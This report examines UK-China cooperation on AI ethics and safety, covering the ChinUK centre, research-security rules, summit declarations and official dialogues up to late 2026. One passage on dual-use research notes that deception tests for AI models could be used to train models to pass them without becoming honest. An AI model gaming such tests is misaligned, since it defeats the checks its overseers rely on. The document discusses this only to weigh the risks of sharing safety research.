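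ChinUK mostly organised meetings. At a workshop in 2020, for instance, Adrian Weller of Cambridge spoke on statistical measures of fairness and Danit Gal, also of Cambridge, on AI ethics in Asia. Such talks rarely change policy, but people can make useful contacts at them. A British scholar who doubts a translation, such as the one that made China look lax on bias, can check it with a colleague in Beijing.

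ChinUK had no regular channel to officials in either country and no authority over any company. It also lists no joint technical work, so the second half of the 2019 plan seems to have gone ahead only in Beijing, where Zeng's group researched symbiosis.

### The argument of the joint paper

Three scholars in Cambridge and two in Beijing wrote ChinUK's main publication, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust relative to fundamental disagreements. This could be true even if disagreements matter more.

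They give three main examples. The first is privacy. China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 alone for failing to protect personal data, but Western writers often assume that China has lax rules. The second is China's social credit system, a patchwork of separate schemes that Western media described as a single score for every citizen. The scores came mostly from financial institutions.

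The third is a phrase in the State Council's 2017 plan for AI. In a widely used translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, took this to mean China would dominate the industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Chinese has no articles, so both translations are possible. But the same passage calls for Chinese AI to reach a "world-leading level", which suggests considerable ambition under either reading.

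The privacy example also proves less than it seems to, because it concerns companies and not the state.

The second half of the argument is that countries can cooperate without first agreeing on values. Some subjects do not need common rules at all. Different societies may reasonably want different standards for AI in healthcare, for example, whereas military AI could cause a war by accident if each country set its own rules. Not everyone accepts this division: some analysts hold that effective AI governance has to be global, as von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge (2026) note in *Global, selective, or both?*

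Even where common rules are necessary, people can support the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and the philosopher John Rawls developed a similar idea, the "overlapping consensus". For example, one government might support a ban on chatbots that manipulate children because manipulation violates a child's autonomy, and another because it harms the family. They could write the ban together without agreeing on which reason is better.

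The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong worries that such norms will be too "thin" to have any moral content. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm should be more robust if several traditions support it, and they cite human rights, which both Western and Buddhist thinkers have defended. That example shows that people from different traditions can endorse the same norm, but it gives less assurance that governments will follow it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

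### When mistrust is justified

Some mistrust does not come from misunderstanding. The United States and China understand each other well enough on AI chips. The United States restricts sales partly to keep the chips from China's armed forces, and China objects because it wants them. The paper also lists China's use of AI to track Uyghurs among the causes of mistrust, and people who distrust China for that reason have not misunderstood what it is doing.

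Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept much of this. They expect "deep and fundamental disagreements" to remain over the relation between the individual and the state, and over how closely civilian and military work should mix. They reply that clearing up misunderstandings will show where the real conflicts are and where cooperation is still possible. They add that two academics can work together productively even if each strongly criticises the other's government.

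They also point out that experts have influenced powerful states and companies before. Arms control specialists helped Washington and Moscow reach a shared understanding of nuclear risks during the Cold War, and scientists helped governments work together to protect the ozone layer. In 2018, after more than 4,000 Google employees protested, the company said it would not renew a contract to analyse military footage. The Google example is weaker now, because in 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

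The answer is a good defence of academic cooperation, but it does not show how far such cooperation can change relations between governments. The paper leaves political tensions and the balance of power largely to later research. Better understanding could even increase mistrust if the other side's intentions prove as hostile as people feared.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. The paper relies on examples and on a workshop of invited scholars, who were presumably more open to cooperation than most. A more recent study, *Lost in Translation* (2026), asked participants what hinders AI governance that respects different cultures. They described ethical frameworks that do not match local values, institutions slow to adapt, and unequal power over who takes part. Better mutual understanding alone would not remove any of these barriers, though the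 study was not specifically about China and Britain.

### What became of the recommendations

The paper makes four main recommendations to universities and researchers, and ChinUK itself acted most clearly on translation.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Translate important papers and reports | The paper came out in Chinese as well as English, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh founded a translation series |
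| Hold major conferences on different continents in turn | FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, met in Seoul in 2022; ICLR, on machine learning, met in Rwanda in 2023 |
| Set up exchanges for doctoral students and new researchers | ChinUK lists none |
| Develop joint research, such as comparing hopes and fears about AI across cultures | ChinUK held more workshops but lists no comparative study of this kind |

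CSER announced that the translation series would bring influential papers and reports to a global audience. The series' reach is hard to establish, and English readers get most of their translations of Chinese AI policy from other groups, such as DigiChina and CSET. Changes in conference locations are also weak evidence of influence, because some conferences were already moving. The paper noted that IJCAI, another large AI conference, had met in Macau in 2019 and that ICLR planned to meet in Ethiopia in 2020.

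The pandemic is probably part of the reason there were no exchanges. China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020, less than five months after ChinUK opened, and did not fully reopen them until January 2023.

### The Royal Society dialogue

ChinUK's founders came closest to a larger institutional setting at an online meeting on 28 and 29 September 2020 between the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting was one of a series of policy dialogues between the two academies, and Zeng and Price both contributed. The Royal Society published a summary in April 2021, but it does not attribute views to any participant or organisation, so it is hard to know who agreed with what.

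The talks covered the state of AI research, ethics, and uses of AI in health and climate science. According to the summary, adding many images of non-white faces to the training data is not enough to prevent unfair errors in facial recognition, and researchers also need better theory for the worst cases. Participants disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. Chinese researchers were working on models with "cognitive empathy", which some hoped would make AI safer, while others warned that talk of general intelligence could cause fear and put the benefits of existing AI at risk.

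The summary attributes differences over trust mostly to culture and circumstances, with the pandemic as its main example. People in China had to show a health code on their phones, and the government was responsible for protecting the data, while Britain used a contact-tracing app designed to preserve privacy. Later events suggest that politics mattered at least as much as culture. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned people's health codes red to keep them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. This caused an outcry in China as well, and the authorities punished five officials.

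The summary also reports that the usual view in China was of AI as a tool, though some people there were working towards symbiosis.

The participants made modest recommendations, none of which committed either academy to spend money. They wanted more joint research in health and climate, AI that needs less energy and data, and fellowships for young scientists that would combine science with ethics and philosophy. They also suggested a study of what AI could learn from standards in manufacturing and finance. The summary mentions ChinUK once, in a list of ethics centres, and separately says that researchers from both countries were working with the Leverhulme Centre on the long-term risks of general AI.

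### After 2021

ChinUK's own list of joint activities ends in 2021, but the partnership continued. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired another workshop in 2022, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). The workshop was no longer really a China-UK event, since its nine speakers included a Brazilian diplomat, a UNESCO official and the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics.

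Since then the two have worked together under other names. ANSO (2025), an alliance of scientific organisations linked to the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad, reported that they launched AIR Net, an international AI research network, at a conference in Beijing on 29 October 2025. Ten days later the two released a report for the World Internet Conference, whose AI safety programme they jointly lead, according to China Daily (2025). The programme was still active in March 2026, when more than 50 experts discussed a new report on frontier risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

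ChinUK looks dormant, since there is no record of recent activity under its name and no announcement that it closed. Some of its people have moved on to the newer projects. Vincent Müller, a philosopher and ChinUK fellow, advises AIR Net and contributed to the 2025 report, which two of ChinUK's research fellows, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, helped to write.

The newer projects are less evenly balanced between the two countries. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and China Daily lists Alibaba, Tencent and two Chinese state internet bodies among its founders. The conference's 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, calls for a system centred on the UN and for "a community with a shared future for humankind", a phrase Xi often uses. It criticises export controls without naming the United States. Its writing group came entirely from Chinese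 institutions and the conference itself, so it is hard to know how much Ó hÉigeartaigh shaped the text.

A critic could fairly say that a Cambridge professor's name makes a statement of Chinese policy look more international. But the contributors included people from Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and the Shanghai AI Lab, and a British researcher has few other chances to discuss catastrophic risks with all of them. AIR Net's joint statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), is less politically charged but also less specific. In it, the network asks researchers to anticipate risks, advise on policy and listen to the public, without mentioning any particular government, law or dangerous capability.

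### How much influence it had

ChinUK's members went on to prominent roles, but this does not show that ChinUK was the reason. Better evidence would be a decision-maker's statement crediting the centre, or a document, grant or appointment that can be traced to it.

By that standard, the best case is the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. Cambridge told a national assessment of university research in 2021 that ChinUK's success had significantly influenced the foundation, which was now putting resources into similar collaborations with China. Cambridge cited a testimonial from the foundation's chief executive but did not name any of the new collaborations. The link is traceable, but Cambridge had a reason to present its work favourably, because the assessment helps decide how much public money universities receive.

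The link to the UN is weaker. Zeng has since served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. But before ChinUK opened, Zeng had led the drafting of the Beijing principles and joined the Chinese science ministry's expert committee, and either would explain the invitations. Gal, who spoke at the launch, also advised a UN panel on digital cooperation, according to a biography published with Gal's article for the British innovation charity Nesta. That panel had reported by June 2019, before ChinUK existed.

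The Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in the Bletchley summit of 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised the British government up to ministerial level, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025). Ties like ChinUK's may have made it easier to invite China. But no public account seems to credit the centre, and Britain had an obvious reason to invite the country with the second most advanced AI industry to a summit on frontier AI.

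Beijing's AI safety institute, Beijing-AISI, has a closer connection through its staff. Zeng is its founding dean, and Dongcheng Zhao, a former ChinUK research fellow, works there. But these people were already Zeng's colleagues, and the city's economy and information technology bureau supervises the institute, according to Beijing Normal University. Beijing-AISI would very likely exist even if Cambridge had never been involved. Zeng would probably also have appeared without Cambridge's involvement at the April 2026 event on Capitol Hill, where scientists from both countries warned of existential risks. The American senator Bernie Sanders convened that event, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University.

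The paper's direct influence also seems small. Gabbott writes in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that it received surprisingly little attention outside a narrow academic circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to develop its themes. He told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American companies, and he later made a similar argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. China's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy supports his view, though DeepSeek has long described general intelligence as its goal.

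Ó hÉigeartaigh compares this sort of work to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking through the Cold War. Some Pugwash scientists also advised their governments, so they could pass on what they learned when the two sides were ready to negotiate. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are much closer to that kind of role now than in 2019, but there is no public sign so far that the British or Chinese government has used their connection in this way.

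## What limits joint research between Britain and China

ChinUK lists no joint technical work, and a similar centre planning such work today would face more checks than ChinUK did in 2019. Britain has since introduced or strengthened four pieces of legislation on research security, which aims to stop foreign partnerships from passing on sensitive knowledge. The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive universities, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that the cumulative burden was deterring some academics from working with China, regardless of the actual risk.

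### How much AI research the two countries share

Joint research has grown despite these limits. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China* (2025) reports a British Council finding that China's share of Britain's AI research collaborations rose from 18 percent in 2018 to 24 percent. Coe, in *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know about UK-China research*, cites the same study but says that joint papers rose from 16 to 24 percent of Britain's total AI output.

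British researchers published 14,279 AI papers in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026). If 24 percent of them had a Chinese co-author, that is about 3,400 papers. If the 24 percent is a share only of papers with a foreign co-author, and those make up between half and two thirds of the total, the number is between 1,700 and 2,300. The higher figure is probably closer, because Coe quotes the study directly. Both estimates are rough, since the total comes from the publisher Elsevier, which may define AI differently from the study.

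The joint papers are also cited more often. On a scale where 1 is the world average for the field, they score 2.1, against 1.64 for papers by British researchers alone. International papers generally attract more citations, so this does not show that a Chinese co-author improves a paper. None of these figures separates safety or ethics from the rest of AI research.

### A project's route through the British checks

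A joint project between a British university and an AI institute in Beijing might have two parts. In the governance part, lawyers and philosophers would compare how the two countries regulate chatbots that manipulate people. In the technical part, computer scientists would develop tests for deception by AI models, and a Chinese researcher would move to Britain to help. The checks apply very unevenly to the two parts.

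| Check, in order | Governance part | Technical part |
|---|---|---|
| Partner screening by the university | Yes | Yes |
| Visa clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) | Not normally | Yes, for the Chinese researcher |
| Export control | Very unlikely | If the technology is on a control list or could have a military use |
| National Security and Investment Act | Very unlikely | If the partner acquires valuable technology or part of a company |
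| National Security Act 2023 | Yes, especially for work meant to influence politics | Yes, mainly the offences on espionage and trade secrets |
| Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) | Optional | Optional |

The university first finds out who owns and funds the institute, and whether the institute works for China's armed forces. Official guidance explains how to do this, but the university makes the judgement itself. Josh MacAlister, an education minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that universities were responsible for assessing their own arrangements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universities* (2025).

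Whether a researcher needs clearance under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) depends on their nationality and subject. A Chinese computer scientist needs it, while an American one does not, and a Chinese philosopher usually does not either. ATAS does not apply to a Chinese researcher who stays in Beijing and works by video call. The Russell Group says that delays in clearing doctoral researchers have led large British companies to withdraw from joint projects.

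Export control could limit joint research because it covers emails and calls as well as goods. It exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and most machine-learning code is not on the control lists. But since 2022 the British government has been able to demand a licence even for unlisted technology if it believes that China's armed forces or police will use it. Whether a project needs a licence may therefore depend more on the Chinese institute's links to those bodies than on the algorithm being shared.

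The investment law applies when a project produces something to sell, so it does not cover a jointly written paper. In July 2022 ministers used the law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, because the technology had possible defence uses.

The National Security Act is the only formal check that may restrict governance research more than technical research. It makes espionage and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign power serious crimes, which few honest researchers need to worry about. Since July 2025, it has also required people to register if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics. A scholar who briefs MPs on a joint paper does not have to register just because a co-author is Chinese, but probably does if a Chinese ministry requested the briefing. The scheme has an "enhanced tier" with much broader duties,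 which covered Russia and Iran but not China when it began. If ministers added China, ordinary research in Britain directed by a Chinese state body could also have to be registered.

A university can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a government team set up in 2022, for advice at any stage. The UK government describes it as voluntary and "not an enforcement body". By November 2025 RCAT had dealt with universities and research institutes more than 3,800 times, and an early progress report listed AI among its topics of key concern. Parallel Parliament records that when an MP asked how many cases involved China and how they ended, ministers declined to publish either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether RCAT mostly helps AI projects with Chinese partners go ahead safely or discourages them.

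Universities disagree about the quality of advice from the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT). The Russell Group calls RCAT's approach highly effective but wants more detail, including reasons when the rules block a project. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises correspondence with a parliamentary committee that describes the team as under-resourced and its advice as generic. Andrew Cainey of the defence think tank RUSI also sees a lack of specific guidance on working with China (RUSI, *Despite Starmer’s ‘China threat’ rhetoric, Britain seeks tighter ties with Beijing*, 2025).

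### What the Chinese partner has to clear

China's data rules restrict academics less than their reputation suggests. Under CAC provisions of March 2024, an institute can send data from academic cooperation abroad without a formal review if it contains no personal information and no "important data". The same exemption covers ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year, so a survey of 2,000 people's views on chatbots would qualify. If the survey included facial or health data, the institute would normally have to sign a standard contract with the British university and file it with the CAC, or obtain a certificate.

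"Important data" always needs a CAC security assessment before it leaves China. The term covers data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability, which is broad enough to worry a cautious institute. The 2024 provisions help by letting institutions treat their data as ordinary unless officials have told them it is important or publicly listed it as such.

China controls technology exports separately. Since 2020 it has required a licence to export some kinds of recommendation and speech software, and it added further AI export controls in 2026.

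No single national permit covers a joint AI project. A Chinese public university or academy usually has to approve the partnership, the foreign money, staff travel and any international conference, and its Party committee has a say in how the institution is run. The law on foreign non-governmental organisations largely exempts exchanges between universities, but a British charity or think tank that wants to run its own activities in China must open a registered office or have a Chinese partner report each activity to the authorities. Because charities and think tanks do much of the West's work on AI governance, the governance part of a joint project may be the harder part to arrange on the Chinese side, particularly if it touches on censorship or policing.

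Chinese researchers may not always be able to travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information, and that those who went anyway were to report their plans. The authorities did not publish this guidance, and the report concerned travel to America, not Britain. But a researcher could disclose a Chinese company's secrets just as easily in Britain, so a British host might do well to plan for meetings in Beijing or online.

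The two governments have tried to make the rules easier to follow. Officials explained their laws on data and intellectual property to each other at a workshop in October 2025. In their 2026 trade talks, the governments agreed to more exchanges between Britain's trade department and the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to the China-Britain Business Council.

### How American lists reach British universities

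American export rules can also bind a British university, even when it complies with British and Chinese rules. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that nobody, American or foreign, may supply with American goods, software or unpublished technology without a licence. The department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. In March it added BAAI, the institute that published the Beijing AI Principles, over alleged links to military AI, which BAAI disputed.

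The list affects joint experiments much more than joint writing, because published research is exempt. A British philosopher can still write a paper with someone at BAAI, but a British laboratory would probably need a licence from the US government to send BAAI an American graphics card or confidential software from an American company.

Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) points to signs that Washington will narrow that exemption for projects or partners that present higher security risks. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic science, announced a coming ban on certain collaborations with organisations on specified US lists. RPI's *General Research Security Requirements*, an American university's guide for its staff, says the ban depends on whether an organisation is listed,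 not on its country alone.

Many British scientists also work with American colleagues. If one member of a three-way project receives American public funding and another works at a listed institute, the simplest solution is to drop the institute. The American rule could then affect British research even though it doesn't directly bind British universities.

### What the science agreements of 2025 and 2026 leave out

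The two science ministries set the priorities for publicly funded joint research, and AI is not one of them. In Beijing on 11 November 2025 they chose climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025). Even in these fields, security concerns rule out government support for some subjects. The statement creates no legal obligations.

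The UK government's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China* explains the choice only briefly, saying that the country stands to benefit in these four fields and that "other areas pose more risk". The same announcement encourages universities to form their own partnerships within the security rules, so the omission is not a ban. But a joint project on AI safety would probably need funding from elsewhere.

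Starmer's visit in January 2026 did not change this. The UK government's *Prime Minister visit to China* (2026) lists new agreements in areas such as services, vocational training and food safety, but none on AI or research. A Chinese account, Zhang's *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (2026), similarly reports 12 intergovernmental documents on trade, farming, culture, market regulation and policing. Premier Li did say China was willing to deepen cooperation on AI, according to Macao News. Britain seems more willing to discuss AI governance with China, which it does through a separate official dialogue, than to fund joint AI research.

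### Chinese money at Jesus College, Cambridge

Other funders may pay for joint research when governments do not, and the British checks barely address whether a funder's money influences scholars' conclusions. The best-documented case is the UK-China Global Issues Dialogue Centre at Jesus College, Cambridge, which was separate from ChinUK, although both had links to the college.

Two Chinese grants paid for much of the centre's early work. *Our work with China*, by Jesus College, Cambridge, lists £200,000 from the NDRC, China's planning agency, in September 2018, and £155,000 from the telecommunications company Huawei in August 2019. The college says the NDRC grant arose from a research partnership run by the British government, and that British officials made the introduction that led to the centre.

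In October 2019 the centre held a meeting on the governance of the digital economy. *How China bought Cambridge* (Williams, 2021) reports that Huawei's grant funded the meeting and that two of the 36 listed participants worked for the company. A report followed in February 2020, *Multilateral Solutions for Global Governance of the Information and Communications Technology Industry*. It mainly proposed an international body, modelled on the World Trade Organization, to oversee the internet (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Internet oversight urged*, 2020).

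Critics accused the college of "reputation laundering". The Spectator's *Cambridge University is kowtowing to China* singles out the report's statement that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, had made all the intellectual property in 5G freely available. The statement was wrong, because Ren had offered in September 2019 to sell a licence for the company's 5G technology. The error favoured the funder, and a careful reviewer should have caught it.

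Williams goes further and calls "digital economy governance" a euphemism for censorship and social control. That seems too strong, because Western governments also use the phrase and the meeting included people from the British government and Parliament.

Jesus College, Cambridge replied that its contract protected academic freedom and that "Huawei cannot veto research findings", according to Pearls and Irritations' *Jesus College Cambridge accused of working with Chinese state in limiting academic*. The college also said that Chinese money made up 1.5 percent of its income over five years. In March 2021 the centre dropped "UK-China" from its name. The college's *Global Issues Dialogue Centre update* attributes this to a shift towards global subjects, while Williams saw an attempt to repair its image.

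In 2021 Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, told Parliament that a centre at the college refused to discuss abuses against Uyghurs for fear of causing offence. He apparently meant the China Centre, a separate body that ran seminars and had received neither grant. The college denied that any topic was banned, but Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reported that the college's own review later raised concerns about the China Centre's "avoidance of controversial topics". In 2022 the college renamed the centre the China Forum and took over its funding.

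There is no public evidence that Huawei or the NDRC changed a finding. But the college's answer is incomplete, because a funder that can choose people and subjects that already suit it has little need for a veto. The 1.5 percent figure also refers to the wrong budget, because the centre owed its start to the NDRC's money, however small that sum was beside the college's total income. The college also had some warning about Huawei. Oxford had stopped accepting new research contracts from the company seven months before Jesus took its grant, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford blocks Huawei contracts amid security concerns* (2019).

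Today's rules would probably not have prevented either grant. The centre exported no sensitive technology and sold no company, and it would have had to register only if its funders had directed it to influence British politics. To avoid the same trouble, a college could publish the contract at the start, keep the funder's staff out of the meeting and have an outsider check every claim about the funder.

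### The case for engagement and the case for restriction

The best argument for engagement is that Britain knows too little about Chinese research. The British Council found that this ignorance makes responsible collaboration harder. EdCentral's *Science and security* reports that RAND Europe and HEPI, two research organisations, also concluded that Britain needs to know much more about China. Reading Chinese documents helps, but Chinese colleagues can explain which ones people follow. Kerry Brown, a China scholar at King's College London, thinks the risk of not engaging on subjects such as AI is "far higher" than the risk of engaging.

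Shared safety methods are a more speculative benefit, since AISI can already test public Chinese models on its own. Joint work would add most by giving access to information outsiders cannot see, such as how a Chinese laboratory tests a model before release, but Chinese companies may be least willing to share that information.

The military risk of joint research is real but hard to measure. China's policy of military-civil fusion lets the armed forces adopt technology from civilian universities. In a study of high-risk ties, CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, recorded 185 cases of joint research between British universities and Chinese institutes or companies. The figure does not show how many of these cases transferred useful technology, and the universities were often unwilling to explain what the projects involved. The Manchester licence is better evidence of the risk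 because ministers examined a specific technology and buyer.

British universities appear to depend on China more for tuition fees than for research grants. Chinese students make up 42 percent of international students at Russell Group universities, which use foreign students' fees to cover losses on research. Cambridge told The Independent that less than 1 percent of its annual research grant income came from China. But Chinese research money is growing. A study of the effects of Brexit found a sixfold increase in joint papers that reported Chinese funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Brexit led UK scholars to seek funding from China, study finds*.

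The Russell Group says it knows of no widespread, credible reports of British universities giving in to economic pressure from foreign states. At least one university outside the group appears to have done so. In early 2025 Sheffield Hallam told Laura Murphy, a professor who studied Uyghur forced labour, to stop that work, after Chinese security officers had questioned its staff in Beijing and China had blocked its website. The university reversed the decision and apologised that October. Since February 2026 university leaders have been able to report such pressure directly to the government.

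The risk of lending legitimacy to a funder is greatest in governance research, where a famous university's name may be worth more to the funder than the findings. Britain's strictest checks apply to technical research, which is sensible for military risk. But this leaves universities, which also need the money, mostly responsible for preventing a repeat of the Jesus College case.

### Whether safety research can stay separate

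Engagement with China would be much easier to defend if researchers could share AI safety work without also making AI more capable. British law does not treat safety research separately from capability research. Decisions under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) and export controls depend on the person, the technology and its likely user, and safety projects are not exempt.

The distinction is often unclear in the science too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. Companies later used this method to turn raw language models into useful chatbots, including ChatGPT. If a British university had developed it with a Beijing institute, they would have advanced both safety and commercial capability. Similarly, work that stops a vision system from being fooled could make a delivery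 robot safer or a military drone more reliable.

The imagined project's tests for deception are harder to judge, because developers could use them either to find and fix dishonest models or to train models to pass the tests without being honest. But the tests add little to a model's general abilities, so the military objection to sharing them is weaker than the objection to sharing a new training method.

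Separation is more practical if the partners divide the materials rather than the subject. The British and Chinese teams could write and publish a test procedure together, then each run it in its own country on that country's models and exchange only summary results. No model weights or confidential code would cross a border, and the published procedure would fall under the export exemptions. But neither team could check that the other had run the tests properly or reported the bad results.

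## Official talks between London and Beijing, and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

British and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023, but they have not promised to warn each other when an AI system gets out of control. Only governments can make that promise, although universities can publish safety tests together. Britain now wants an agreement among the G20, whose members include the United States, China and most other large economies.

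### Why Britain invited China to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. He invited China because he thought a serious strategy for AI had at least to try to include all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had put under sanctions, also objected. The timing was awkward, because newspapers had reported in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. (He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.)

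China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the summit and signed its declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which included Britain and the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to rather little. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, though they accepted that these might differ between countries. They also called on developers to be more open, and promised to support research and to meet again in 2024. The declaration contains no enforcement provisions and no duty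 to report incidents, and Europeans TODAY points out that it did not set up a hotline.

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the invitation politically difficult but correct. He describes Britain as a bridge between Washington and Beijing, and notes that both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. That fairly describes the meeting, but it is less clear that Britain changed how the two powers dealt with each other. They held their first official talks on AI six months later, but Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged those themselves at a summit in California two weeks after Bletchley.

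### Who signed what at the later summits

| Summit and text | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: the declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023: the statement on testing before release | Not included | Backed it | Backed it |
| Seoul, May 2024: the ministers' statement | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025: the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
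| New Delhi, February 2026: the leaders' declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

About 60 countries and organisations, including France and India, signed the Paris text. Britain refused, arguing that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against heavy regulation, but Britain denied that it was following Washington. Its complaint had some basis, since the Paris text contained much less about catastrophic risk than Bletchley's. Britain's refusal also separated it from China, which signed the text and which Britain had brought into these summits 15 months earlier.

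More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relies mostly on voluntary initiatives. Both texts in the table that all three governments signed are therefore general. Vague wording does not guarantee agreement, though, since the Paris statement was also general and not all three signed it. No summit has yet produced roughly what Britain would like to achieve in 2027, a text that gives outsiders a specific role in checking frontier models and that both Washington and Beijing accept.

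### Ministers' visits and the dialogue of May 2026

David Lammy, then foreign secretary, went to Beijing and Shanghai in October 2024. As the visit began, Singer urged him to raise AI safety, because he saw it as one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests had come together. Neither government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model inside a power grid to deceive the people in charge of it. He recommended three proposals from a statement that Western and Chinese scientists had signed:

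- Governments would agree how their AI safety authorities could convene in an emergency, and what minimum preparations each country should make.
- They would set up a system of safety assurance, so that developers did not go ahead with models above a certain level of risk.
- They would pay for independent research on how to verify developers' own safety tests.

Singer thought these were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or expose what either side's models could do. He did not want Britain to discuss every topic, since Chinese rules on political content conflict with British commitments to free expression. He also wanted British officials to check any technical exchange for what it might teach Chinese developers.

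The visit did not lead to an agreement on AI, and nor did Keir Starmer's in January 2026. The most substantial official contact came four months later, with the dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026. (The meeting also appears with the year 2025. But MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) came out on the day itself and says it was a Wednesday, as 20 May was in 2026.)

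| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department | Chris Jones, director of technology and analysis at the Foreign Office |
| Others present | The NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC | The science department, the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business and Trade and the embassy in Beijing |

The choice of Sun suggests China's Foreign Ministry treats AI at least partly as a question of international security. The other Chinese delegates could speak for most of the country's AI policy, from growth targets to chatbot filing. Neither list includes a body that tests frontier models, though Britain's science department may have represented AISI, which is part of it.

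According to MLex, the two sides discussed AI's opportunities and challenges and their policies. They agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance and development, supported more practical cooperation, and said they would stay in touch about global governance. MLex's summary includes no joint test, crisis line or system for reporting incidents, and no date for another meeting.

This is a summary of an official statement in Chinese, and Beijing had good reason to present the meeting as cooperative. A British account might well have said more about disagreements or security. But the statement is unlikely to have left out a major agreement, because if officials had agreed on incident reporting in May, the head of MI6 would probably not have needed to ask for it in December.

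The two foreign ministers met in June for their strategic dialogue, which seems to have produced no agreement on AI. By early December, there was no public sign of a second round of the AI dialogue.

### What the head of MI6 asked for

Blaise Metreweli ran technology and innovation at MI6 before becoming its chief. On 5 December 2026 she spoke at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. These were only her second public remarks as chief, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (Holden, 2026).

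Most of the speech was not about China. The official text, Metreweli (2026), *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, describes a world between peace and war, in which states commit hostile acts that no doctrine or settled norm covers. Governments struggle to know when to respond, which raises the risk of misunderstanding. Metreweli thinks increasingly autonomous tools could make this much more dangerous. She also speaks of the value of "quiet channels" to adversaries, who she says are often just as concerned about the changes under way.

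Britain can talk to Beijing about AI without trusting it. Metreweli said that China still challenges Britain's security, but that the two countries could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and the principle that humans must stay in control. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying that the Chinese government has "a valuable voice" in managing the technology.

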